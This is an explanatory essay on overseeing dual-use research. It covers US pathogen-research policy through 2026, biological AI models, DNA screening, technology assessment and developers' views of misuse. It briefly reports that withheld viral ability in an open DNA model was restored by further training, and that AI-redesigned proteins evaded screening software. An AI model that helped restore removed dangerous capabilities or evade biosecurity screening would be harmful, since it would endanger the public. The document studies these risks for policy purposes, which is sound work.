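The review came only after the viruses had been created, Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September, and editors and referees had read the manuscripts. By then, the board could only advise on what to publish. Someone reviewing the original proposals could have suggested a different experiment or asked how the teams planned to publish if they succeeded.

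### From the researcher to the funder

On 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting, the government issued its first general policy on dual-use research of concern. It told federal agencies to search the projects they funded for work on 15 dangerous agents and toxins that might produce any of seven effects, much like the Fink report's classes. According to Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, further rules followed in February 2013, a month after influenza researchers ended their pause. A 2014 policy then gave universities and other institutions their own part in the process, which worked as follows:

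1. The lead researcher checked whether the project involved a listed agent and might produce one of the effects.
2. A committee of at least five people at the institution judged whether the work was of concern. It weighed how easily someone could misuse the results, how bad the consequences would be and what defences existed, against what the research might contribute to health or knowledge.
3. If the work was of concern, the institution told the funder within 30 days and sent it a draft risk-mitigation plan within 90. A plan could change the experiment, tighten security, require tests of whether existing medicines would still work, or set out how and when the researchers would publish.
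4. The funder approved or changed the plan. If the remaining risk was too high, it could ask the researchers to leave details out of a paper, see whether the work should be classified, or refuse the money.

The process depends heavily on its first step. The lead researcher knows the most about the experiment but also has the most to lose from a delay, and the committee members may be the researcher's colleagues.

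In 2014 the government also paused funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a microbe new or stronger abilities, on influenza, SARS and MERS. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* quotes NIH as saying it had funded such studies because they help officials judge which viruses might cause a pandemic. The pause ended in 2017, when the health department adopted a separate review for the riskiest projects.

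A 2024 policy was meant to combine the two systems. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy would send more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have, which had worried many scientists. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

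### The 2025 order and the rules in late 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that institutions had already prepared for the 2024 rules when NIH withdrew its instructions for following them.

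The order also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH told researchers in its *Implementation Update* to check their own projects for work that might qualify. In June, NIH ended its support for such work in countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest.

On 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The new policy drops the list of agents and covers any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can cause harm. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if serious consequences for society could follow. If an outcome is only possible, a single independent body reviews the project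 before the funder decides.

| | 2012 and 2014 policies | 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | 15 agents and toxins, and seven effects | A longer list of agents, with a separate category for possible pandemic pathogens | Any harmful biological agent, and seven outcomes |
| Who flags a project | The researcher, then the institution's committee | The same | The same, with written declarations that the funder checks |
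| What the plan is for | Reducing the risks of the research | The same | Changing the research so that it stays outside the ban |
| Who decides | The funder | The funder, after a higher-level review for the riskiest category | The funder, after a recommendation from the independent body |
| Position in late 2026 | Replaced | Replaced | Issued, but not yet fully in operation |

The most important change may be in the plan's purpose. Under the earlier policies, a researcher could sometimes go ahead with a dangerous experiment by adding precautions. The new policy states that a plan cannot be used to allow such work. Yet a footnote tells reviewers to weigh any help the research gives to vaccines and treatments against its harms. It is unclear how they should do this under a ban with no obvious place for exceptions. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch,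 who supports stricter controls, as saying that in practice the policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

The policy sets an unusual standard of foresight, under which a project has the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts in the field would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. A researcher who fails to recognise and report an unexpected danger can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. As a result, cautious researchers will probably report too much or avoid the subject.

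The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the categories are so broad that shutting down the research would impede the response to future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for investing in safe facilities and training instead.

The policy is therefore the current government-wide rule, but much of what it requires was still not in place in November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects the agency had already identified as potentially dangerous will stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements. Agencies had until 18 October to establish the independent body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with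 entries up to 16 November, still listed the policy as a future change and included no NIH guidance for it. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees.

### How many projects reviewers flag, and how well they agree

Before 2025 the system flagged few projects. In 2012 NIH officials reported screening about 380 outside projects and finding ten of concern. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that only three projects had gone through the health department's special review in roughly the review's first five years. These numbers could mean that dangerous research is rare, or that researchers and funders seldom referred it for review.

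The 2025 order affected many more awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and other diseases, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. NIH's deputy director had listed another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis bacteria often become drug-resistant naturally, and scientists who study this have to work with resistant strains. A rule based on outcomes can easily cover that work, even though tuberculosis makes a poor weapon because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

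NIH staff disagreed about which projects belonged on the list. According to an agency statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at its infectious disease institute identified projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged did not. The deputy director ordered them to submit the full list, and NIH said the staff had "inappropriately made an assessment". The dispute was partly about whether to list only the projects staff judged dangerous or every project that might be.

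An earlier case required a similar judgment. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how NIH managers in 2016 sent proposed experiments on bat coronaviruses to an internal committee to decide whether they counted as gain-of-function research under the funding pause. The committee let the experiments proceed. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group that is very critical of this research, but the emails show that people inside one agency could read the same proposal differently.

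These disputes are only the ones that became public, so they are weak evidence of how often reviewers disagree. A better test would give the same proposals to many committees without telling them what the others had decided. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues did something similar for ordinary grant review. They had 43 reviewers assess the scientific merit of 25 NIH applications and found almost no agreement between reviewers of the same application. Judging possible misuse is probably no easier, since reviewers must also imagine what a stranger would do. In 2020 Sam Weiss Evans and colleagues argued in *Science* that governments should test their biosecurity rules experimentally, because so many of them rest on untested assumptions.

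In 2009 the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science reported on a survey of 10,000 of the association's life scientists, about a fifth of whom replied. Some 15% of those who replied had changed their behaviour because of worries about misuse, for example by dropping a project, turning down a collaboration or saying less about their results. People who worry about misuse were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may be lower. Still, the survey suggests that some scientists hold back without any rule requiring it. Nobody counts the studies they abandon, so some of the research lost to caution goes unrecorded. However, Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert, who ran seminars for life scientists in many countries, found that most had barely thought about biological weapons. Urbina and colleagues later described a similar lack of attention to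 misuse in their own work.

None of this shows whether review has prevented an attack. Biological attacks are too rare to compare outcomes with and without review, and a plan that prevented one would leave no trace. There is better evidence on the burdens of review and on how much its results depend on who applies a definition.

### Models that design molecules and genomes

Biological AI tools are models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. Scientists use them to predict what a molecule does or to design a new one. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous agent. The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. The rules apply once someone proposes to make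 or modify the agent in a laboratory. The White House will also convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a ban on funding.

There is a case for starting oversight at the laboratory, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and most people who use these tools want to develop medicines or better crops. But this leaves the check to the laboratory, and someone who downloads a published model to misuse it will not file a federal declaration.

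Some developers have added their own safeguards by leaving data out of training. The Evo 2 team trained its open model on DNA from all domains of life but excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. As intended, the model performed poorly on those viruses. EvolutionaryScale removed many viral and toxin-related sequences from the training data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3.

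Excluding data leaves researchers who study those viruses for good reasons with a worse tool. It also gives less protection once the weights are public. In 2025 James Black and colleagues recovered some of Evo 2's missing ability by training it further on publicly available sequences from viruses that infect people. Developers of general-purpose models filter data too, but a gap in a specialised model is particularly easy to fill if the missing data comes in a standard format from a well-known archive.

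That weakness has led some scientists to propose controls on the data itself. Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues suggested "Biosecurity Data Levels" in *Science* in 2026, modelled on the safety levels of laboratories. Most biological data would stay open. The upper levels would cover a small amount of mostly new data, such as measurements linking changes in a virus to how well it spreads. Researchers would have to prove their identity or work on secure computers to use this data. The proposal can do little about data that is already public. Someone would also have to assign the levels, and they would face the same difficult judgments as the committees that review experiments.

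Tiered access has already worked for at least one paper. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that software that screens DNA orders missed many of them. The researchers helped to improve the software before publishing. They published their findings but gave the sensitive data to an independent organisation, which decides who may see it. The advisory board had wanted a similar arrangement for the bird-flu papers in 2011.

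Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined about 375 biological AI models and found that only 3% had any safeguard. Many of the models could hardly help anyone do harm, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. In a more informative study, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 57 leading biological AI tools and judged that 13 had high potential for misuse. Eight of the 13 were fully open. The ratings are expert judgments about what a tool might contribute, and they don't measure whether anyone would succeed with it.

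A design also has to become physical DNA before it can hurt anybody, and most laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, which can check the sequence and the customer. Harvard Medical School lists new NIH rules that give federally funded researchers until 13 July 2027 to start buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. The same requirement applies to machines for making DNA in the laboratory by 11 October 2027. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable for those researchers and urges Congress to extend it to everybody else. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) discusses general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA screening as separate parts of prevention. That division makes sense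 because safeguards in one area may stop a misuser who gets past those in another.

### What would carry over to other AI components

Specialised biological models fit this kind of review best, because their developers choose the training data deliberately and know roughly which abilities they want, and reviewers can name the outcomes to avoid. Many are also built at universities with public grants. Before training, a funder could ask applicants whether the data includes dangerous viruses, what the model should be able to do with them and whether they intend to publish the weights. Developers could then plan to remove some data or keep the model behind an interface. Unlike the bird-flu board, the reviewers would see the project while it could still be changed.

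General-purpose models are much harder to review this way. Unlike an experiment on a virus, a single training run teaches a large language model to write poems, fix software and explain microbiology. Developers could declare that their model might give harmful biological help, but that is true of every capable model, so reviewers could not use the declaration to decide which one to stop. Reviewers can learn more from tests of a trained model, including trials of whether it helps novices with laboratory work. But by then the developer has paid for the training and will want to release the model. Ethics review at AI conferences tends to come even later, after researchers have finished their work.

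The problem with the smaller components is instead that a class broad enough to cover their misuse would also cover a lot of ordinary work. A committee could easily have named the likely misuses of face-swapping software in advance, and a class such as "makes it easier to impersonate a real person" is about as clear as those in the Fink report. But it would also include film effects, dubbing and research on detecting fakes. Reviewers would have to judge thousands of ordinary projects, whereas NIH screened a few hundred. The tuberculosis suspensions suggest that applying a broad class quickly and by its wording can halt ordinary work.

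The system also depends on funders being able to withhold money. The Congressional Research Service found that even in biology, federal policy generally did not cover privately funded research, apart from rules on possessing and transferring certain listed agents. The 2025 order called for a strategy, due within 180 days, to cover such research. The July 2026 policy requires institutions with federal life sciences funding to report potentially dangerous work that others pay for, but it can only encourage institutions without that federal funding to do the same. According to the policy, a complete ban would need a new law.

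Private companies do most of the work on the largest AI models, and volunteers maintain many of the small components. Neither group depends on research grants as a university virologist does, so a government that wanted to review their plans would need a statute like the European AI Act or some other leverage, such as access to public computing facilities. For a university team that does depend on grants, the funder could start by asking for one page on likely misuse and the intended form of release while the team can still change both.

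## Technology assessment and the limits of early foresight

A team that describes likely misuse in a grant application knows very little about how people will use the result. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a young technology, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects become evident only after people have built them into products and come to depend on them.

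Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, meant to inform decisions while people can still change those effects. Its practitioners struggled with Collingridge's dilemma before he described it.

### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge did not expect better predictions to solve the problem. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wanted people to prefer technologies they could correct quickly and cheaply after a mistake. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". If nobody could estimate that cost, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them would waste less money. He also wanted society to keep several alternatives available and to keep monitoring a technology after people came to depend on it. His examples of inflexible technology included nuclear power,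 large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

Applied to AI components, this advice seems to favour hosted access over open weights, which nobody can recall. But Collingridge also thought that many small units leave society more options than a few large ones do. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that the producer cannot cut off a country that uses open weights. Open weights therefore protect users from a maker's later decisions, but they also stop the maker from correcting its own mistakes. Releasing in stages is probably the closest a maker can come to following Collingridge's advice, because every step except the last is reversible.

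### How the main methods work

The best-known form of technology assessment is the expert report for a legislature. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. Typically, a committee asked for a study, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, decided whether to approve it. Staff then worked with a panel of outside experts and interested groups, sent drafts to reviewers, and published a report that gave Congress options without recommending one. Several European parliaments set up their own offices, including France's in 1983 and Britain's in 1989. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) took up similar work in 2002.

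Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers developed in the 1980s, brings users and critics into the design process. An organiser finds out who is working on a technology and what they expect from it, then writes scenarios in which customers, regulators and opponents react to the developers' plans. These groups work through the scenarios at a workshop, and the developers apply what they learn to the design. Genus and Stirling note that the participants can include insurers and activist groups, who may give a product legitimacy or withhold it.

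The political scientist David Guston and his colleagues practised anticipatory governance at a nanotechnology centre at Arizona State University. They combined studies of several plausible futures with public discussion and placed social scientists in laboratories to ask researchers about their decisions as they made them. This work continues throughout a research programme, so it does not depend on a single early judgment.

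Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, proposed a method with three levels. The technology level concerns features that nearly all products of a technology will share, such as radioactive waste from nuclear energy. Brey thinks engineers can supply most of what an ethicist needs to know at this level. The artifact level concerns types of device or procedure, and the application level concerns particular uses by particular people. At these two levels the ethicist has to forecast, using existing studies and discussions with engineers, historians, sociologists and marketing experts. Science fiction can also supply ideas, if someone checks that they are plausible. Brey adds that ethicists will sometimes need to make their own forecasts of abuse, because general studies of the future may not reveal it.

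Suppose a university group is developing a face-recognition module that compares two photographs and estimates how likely they are to show the same person. The table lists a typical question from each method.

| Method | When | A question about the module |
|---|---|---|
| Report for a legislature | When face recognition has become a public issue | Should the law limit how police and shops search crowds for faces? |
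| Constructive assessment | While the group is choosing features | How would a bank, a police force and a civil liberties group react to a version that searches a million faces? |
| Anticipatory governance | Repeatedly, from the grant to the release | Why this dataset, and what would the group change if stalkers were likely to use the module? |
| Brey's technology level | Once the group has chosen the technique | Is it a problem in itself to identify people who have not agreed to it? |
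| Brey's artifact level | Once the group can describe the module | Does the module only check a claimed identity, or can it also find a stranger's name? |
| Brey's application level | Before release, and again for each planned product | What could an abusive former partner do with it? |

The artifact question could lead directly to a design change. Unlocking a phone requires only a comparison of two faces, so the group could leave out the search function without harming users who want to unlock their phones. An integrator could still build a search by running the comparison over many photographs, so leaving it out makes misuse harder but does not prevent it. The legislature's question comes too late for this group, though its answer could affect everyone who uses face recognition.

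### How accurate technology forecasts have been

All these methods involve some forecasting. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined how well 769 past forecasts turned out, and was able to verify 435. The forecasts came from 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s, and all were for at least ten years ahead. A forecast normally counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the predicted time span, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 47 of the 128 technology forecasts (37%) succeeded.

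Numerical trend analysis succeeded most often, 48% of the time. Scenarios succeeded 30% of the time and expert judgment only 16%, which is discouraging because assessors rely heavily on both. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report, so the 16% figure is weak evidence about experts in general. Mullins also found that every method did better than uninformed guessing.

Forecasts about computing have a better record than other technology forecasts. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 about the year 2000. The panel rated fewer than half as good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication as correct. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested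 nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. They also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

These studies mainly test whether people can predict technical progress and its timing. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* defines technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, characteristics, performance or spread of a technology, which leaves out what people will use it for. Kott and Perconti's (2018) *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* examined forecasts of weapons and unmanned systems, but those forecasts also concerned which technologies would appear. A hit rate of 37% or 80% therefore does not estimate how often a maker will foresee misuse.

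The most relevant evidence is an older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compared American predictions from that half-century with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technical change, and specific expertise made no apparent difference. Misuse is an effect of technology, so these findings are a reason not to expect makers to predict it accurately, however well they know their own software.

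Misuse may nevertheless be easier to foresee than most effects, because misusers' motives change slowly. *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* discusses an application that regulators brought under control only after it had appeared. The people who developed the underlying technology probably did not foresee it, but perhaps they should have, given how often pornography, gambling and loan sharking had been the first to exploit new technology. Collingridge thought that people could avoid big mistakes with a technology they knew little about by studying similar past decisions. The face-recognition group could list stalking as a likely misuse on this basis. A maker also rarely needs to predict the date of a misuse correctly, as Mullins's scoring required of forecasts. Predicting how many people will misuse the module and how much harm they will do is much harder, and comparing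 predicted with actual misuse would be a better test of both.

### Speculation, capture and lack of influence

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the best-known criticism of speculative ethics in a 2007 article about nanotechnology. He objected to arguments that begin with "if this ever became possible" and soon treat the possibility as a fact that demands a response now. Such arguments use up attention that existing problems need. *What is anticipatory ethics about?* similarly criticizes "double forecasting", in which someone has to guess an unintended consequence and then its effects, so the chance of error grows with each guess. If a forecast that a product will appear has a 37% chance of being right, and a forecast of how people would then use it has a 50% chance, both will be right less than one time in five.

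Brey accepts that forecasts will always miss things, but he thinks better methods can make them reliable enough to be useful. The record gives this view only limited support. Trend analysis did best in Mullins's study, but it needs a series of past figures, which nobody has for a misuse that hasn't happened yet. Brey also describes the more cautious option of considering only the features that nearly all applications will share. For the face-recognition group, that would mean asking about identification without consent and ignoring most particular misusers. This approach is more reliable but finds fewer problems, including fewer that the group could fix by changing a feature.

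The strongest reply is that anticipation is meant to prepare people, so a scenario can be useful even if it never comes true. Guston compares anticipation to physical exercise, which makes people stronger for tasks they have not yet thought of. Genus and Stirling report a similar view in work on responsible innovation, which treats anticipation as exploring possibilities instead of making predictions. Nordmann himself later called for a search for alternative scenarios and technical options. If the face-recognition group prepares for stalkers by limiting the number of searches and keeping a log, the same measures will help against a corrupt police officer, even if nobody imagined that case.

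Valuing scenarios for how well they prepare people, rather than for their accuracy, has two weaknesses. First, assessors need another test, such as whether teams that used the scenarios changed their designs or reacted faster to misuse. Without one, they can call almost any exercise a success. Second, the maker may not be able to act later. Once a group has published a model's weights, it must depend largely on defences that other people build.

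Critics also worry that the promoters of a technology will capture its assessment. Genus and Stirling argue that people working on responsible innovation can end up asking how to introduce a technology that powerful organisations already favour, when they should also ask whether to choose a different one. Constructive assessment has tended to involve scientists, funders and firms more than ordinary citizens. A face-recognition company could, for example, invite mild critics to a workshop and then advertise the workshop as proof that it is responsible. Collingridge wanted groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto. That would prevent capture, but it could block most general-purpose components, because someone can reasonably object to almost any of them. *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* argues that failing to innovate can also be irresponsible.

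Assessments can also be thorough and fair yet change very little, since legislators can ignore them. But Congress drew on a 1985 OTA report, which found that the law on electronic surveillance had not kept up with communications technology, when it wrote the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. AI developers are harder to influence this way. The United Nations panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so firms often make decisions about training data, safeguards and release internally. A report to a legislature influences those decisions mainly if it leads to a law or if the firms expect one.

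### Public assessments of general-purpose AI in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose AI is especially difficult to evaluate through technology assessment because its uses are open-ended. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the technology's future "remarkably uncertain". Some of the experts involved thought severe dangers to public safety were decades away, while others thought such dangers could arrive within a few years.

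GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) dealt with open-ended use by grouping possible harms into five broad risks. One of these, unsafe systems, combines accidents with misuse by covering both inaccurate answers and help for malicious users. GAO said it was difficult to make definitive statements because the technology was changing quickly and companies kept some technical information private. Like the OTA, it offered policy options, including doing nothing new. Its short *Science & Tech Spotlight* (December 2025) was more definite, stating that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. That is useful to legislators, but it doesn't help a maker decide which misuses to design against.

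In the second international report, Bengio and colleagues limited the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping subjects such as bias and copyright from the first edition. They added more specific scenarios and forecasts, drawing on research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute. They also described an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait.

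Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted on a possibility, as the preparedness argument recommends. The policy institute IISD notes that Bengio and colleagues' report also calls for preparation outside the companies, including stronger critical infrastructure and tools to detect AI-generated content.

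In preliminary findings published in July 2026, the 40-member United Nations panel sorted models by how they are released instead of trying to list every use. It rated a developer's ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models and "almost none" for open ones. This avoids much of the forecasting problem, because a developer can know how it will release a model without knowing who will use it. But the rating covers only how well a developer could respond to misuse, so harmless and dangerous open models get the same rating.

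The panel also recommends watching how people use AI systems after release, through incident reports and anonymised usage data. This resembles the continued monitoring that Collingridge wanted, but developers have no common standard for analysing usage without invading privacy. The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), when many of the models it examined will probably have successors.

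## Studies of what developers believe, write and build

Companies and volunteers design most AI components without outside assessment, so whether anyone considers misuse at design time depends largely on the developers. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed developers, read what they write about the effects of their work, and traced what other people have built on it.

### How engineers divide responsibility

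Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily accepted that such systems could do harm, but nearly always thought preventing it was someone else's job, usually someone at another point in the supply chain.

Interviewees who worked closer to a final use felt more in control. An academic who had developed a general way of optimising models could think of no worrying use of it beyond the abuses possible with any machine learning. Another upstream developer compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer turns the pipes into gun barrels. Further down the chain, an engineer who had assembled a translation demonstration from existing parts knew that its output could be biased, but thought the client who deployed it had final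 responsibility. The technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients was confident that nobody could easily repurpose his app, and his company checked who its customers were. Yet he was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

The academic's answer is reasonable for such a general method. The translation engineer has less of an excuse, because he could name the problem but expected the next engineer to know about it.

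Widder and Nafus trace these attitudes to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. Someone who installs an object detector needs to know only that an image goes in and labelled boxes come out, so the detector's maker can change its internal code without breaking other people's programs. But the maker doesn't need to know what the boxes will be used for either.

A company researcher who talked to customers said that software engineers often filled in the ethics assessments, although he knew more about how people used the product. Some teams had contractors write their model cards. A man working on a machine-learning framework knew all his current clients but expected to lose track once there were 10,000 of them.

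Developers could see more harmful uses outside their roles at work. One interviewee, who worked on a general-purpose framework, described friends asking whether his job meant getting people killed by drones. He felt he couldn't deny it, because people had used AI for that. He could name a harmful use as soon as somebody asked him, so his difficulty was not a lack of imagination.

As an alternative, Widder and Nafus recommend located accountability, an idea from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. It starts from the fact that nobody sees a whole supply chain. Instead of asking each developer to predict every use, it makes people answerable for what they can see from where they stand, and for their relationships with suppliers and users. Widder and Nafus describe three ways to apply it:

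- Developers keep their separate modules but add what they learn to a shared record. A company that finds a new problem during deployment would add it to the original maker's model card.
- Companies strengthen the links between modules. Customers ask suppliers hard questions, contracts set limits on use, and developers hear about incidents involving similar products.
- Developers give up modularity and build each system with the people it will affect. One team spent 19 months in weekly meetings with community health workers to make a patient intake form.

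The last of these would mean not making general-purpose components at all. The other two suit a company with known customers, and would help honest integrators avoid accidents and bias. They would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because someone planning blackmail won't contribute to the model card, and the maintainer of a free library may have no relationship with most of the people who download it.

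The interviews are good evidence of how some developers reason, but not of how common that reasoning is. Widder and Nafus recruited interviewees through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals, and all but one were men. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, lists modularity among four common barriers to responsible practice, along with a belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act and organisational culture. That is a literature review, so it adds no new sample of developers.

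### A deepfake project that opposed pornography

Developers might do more about misuse if they recognised it as their own problem. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) studied a project whose leaders did recognise it. The project makes free software for deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. Its leaders had published a statement against non-consensual and other unethical uses, and banned even discussion of pornography from their forums. Widder and colleagues interviewed eleven developers, moderators and users, all of them men.

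The leaders knew which misuse to expect, but believed they could not prevent it. One reason was that they had released the code under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use it for any purpose. They described the licence as a limit on what they could do, although they had chosen it themselves. By the time of the interviews, they would have needed the consent of many anonymous contributors to change it.

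Participants had also considered adding a filter for pornographic content or a watermark that marked videos as fake. Many saw no point, because anyone can delete such a feature from open code. One leader feared it would make things worse by driving users to an unrestricted copy of the software with no moderators or ethical rules. Participants also made the familiar arguments that the technology was inevitable and that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting.

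One participant disagreed about the filter. He thought most people who wanted to make pornography had little interest in how the software worked, so a built-in restriction would stop many of them, though not the very good programmers. Similarly, other participants said the difficulty of making a realistic deepfake kept some bad actors away. But the leaders were working to make the software better and easier to use, which would gradually remove that obstacle. Both sides made claims about how much effort misusers will put in, which interviews can't settle.

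The leaders refused to help people who asked for advice on making pornography and banned them, which they thought was the strongest measure available. But one leader who sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports tried not to read those details, because he wanted to use the reports to improve the software. He acknowledged that someone could argue he should ban those users.

Pressure from other companies also affected the project. Google had removed it from search results, and GitHub, which hosts the code, had put it behind a login page. A leader adopted a code of conduct to get the login page removed, and also worked with GitHub to clear pornographic images from old discussions. The leaders' own ethical views mattered too, but a hosting site could evidently get a volunteer project to change its behaviour without a law requiring it.

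Widder and colleagues chose the project because its developers were unusually willing to discuss ethics. A rival project's page linked directly to a pornographic website. Other deepfake developers may therefore care less about misuse than those interviewed. The interviews also rely on people's accounts of their own conduct. But one project is enough to show that developers can foresee a misuse, sincerely oppose it and still release a component with no technical safeguard against it.

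### What downstream developers worry about

Developers who build products on other people's models are closer to the final use. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 86 people with similar experience. They also classified 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near-harm from AI. In the interviews, the researchers asked about safety concerns without defining safety, so developers answered with what came to mind. In the survey, they named each concern and asked how important it was.

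| Concern | Interviewees who raised it, out of 18 | Survey respondents who rated it very or extremely important | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 78% | 32% |
| Unreliable models | 8 | 87% | 50% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 87% | 2% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 81% | 31% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 87% | 28% |

Some incidents fall under more than one concern. Malicious use here includes stealing training data through a product and using the product to generate harmful content.

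Only five of the 18 interviewees brought up malicious use, but 87% of the survey respondents called it important when they saw it on a list. The gap fits the experience of Urbina and colleagues, who had never thought about misuse of their drug-discovery software until an outsider asked. It doesn't measure the effect of reminding people about misuse, though, because the two groups answered different questions.

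Respondents rated everything in the survey highly, so the ratings are weak evidence of their priorities. Their reports of what they do are more informative. On a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority), testing a model's behaviour scored 3.22 and testing against misuse scored 2.94. Respondents also refined their systems less often to deal with misuse than to improve the model's behaviour. Collecting users' feedback about safety scored lowest of all the practices in the survey, although feedback is one of the few ways to learn about a misuse that nobody predicted.

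Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse given how often it occurs. The incident figures support this only weakly. The database depends on what people notice and submit, and a leak of private data is much easier to miss than a public fake. The incidents also did not come from products made by the developers in the study. The interview sample may be unusual too, because the researchers contacted 667 Hugging Face users and only 13 gave an interview. The other five interviewees came from the researchers' own network.

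Surveys of researchers can also be hard to interpret because papers define "dual use" differently. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025), which reports a survey on software that writes text, defines the term to include unintended consequences, while other work in the field limits it to intentional, harmful reuse. Under the broader definition, someone who worries only about biased output could say yes to a question about dual use, so a high rate of concern would not show that researchers had thought about misuse.

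### Impact statements and ethics review

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to describe the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words. About 10% of authors effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable", which the organisers allowed for theoretical or very general work. The share was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications. Authors used more words for benefits and strengths than for harms and limitations.

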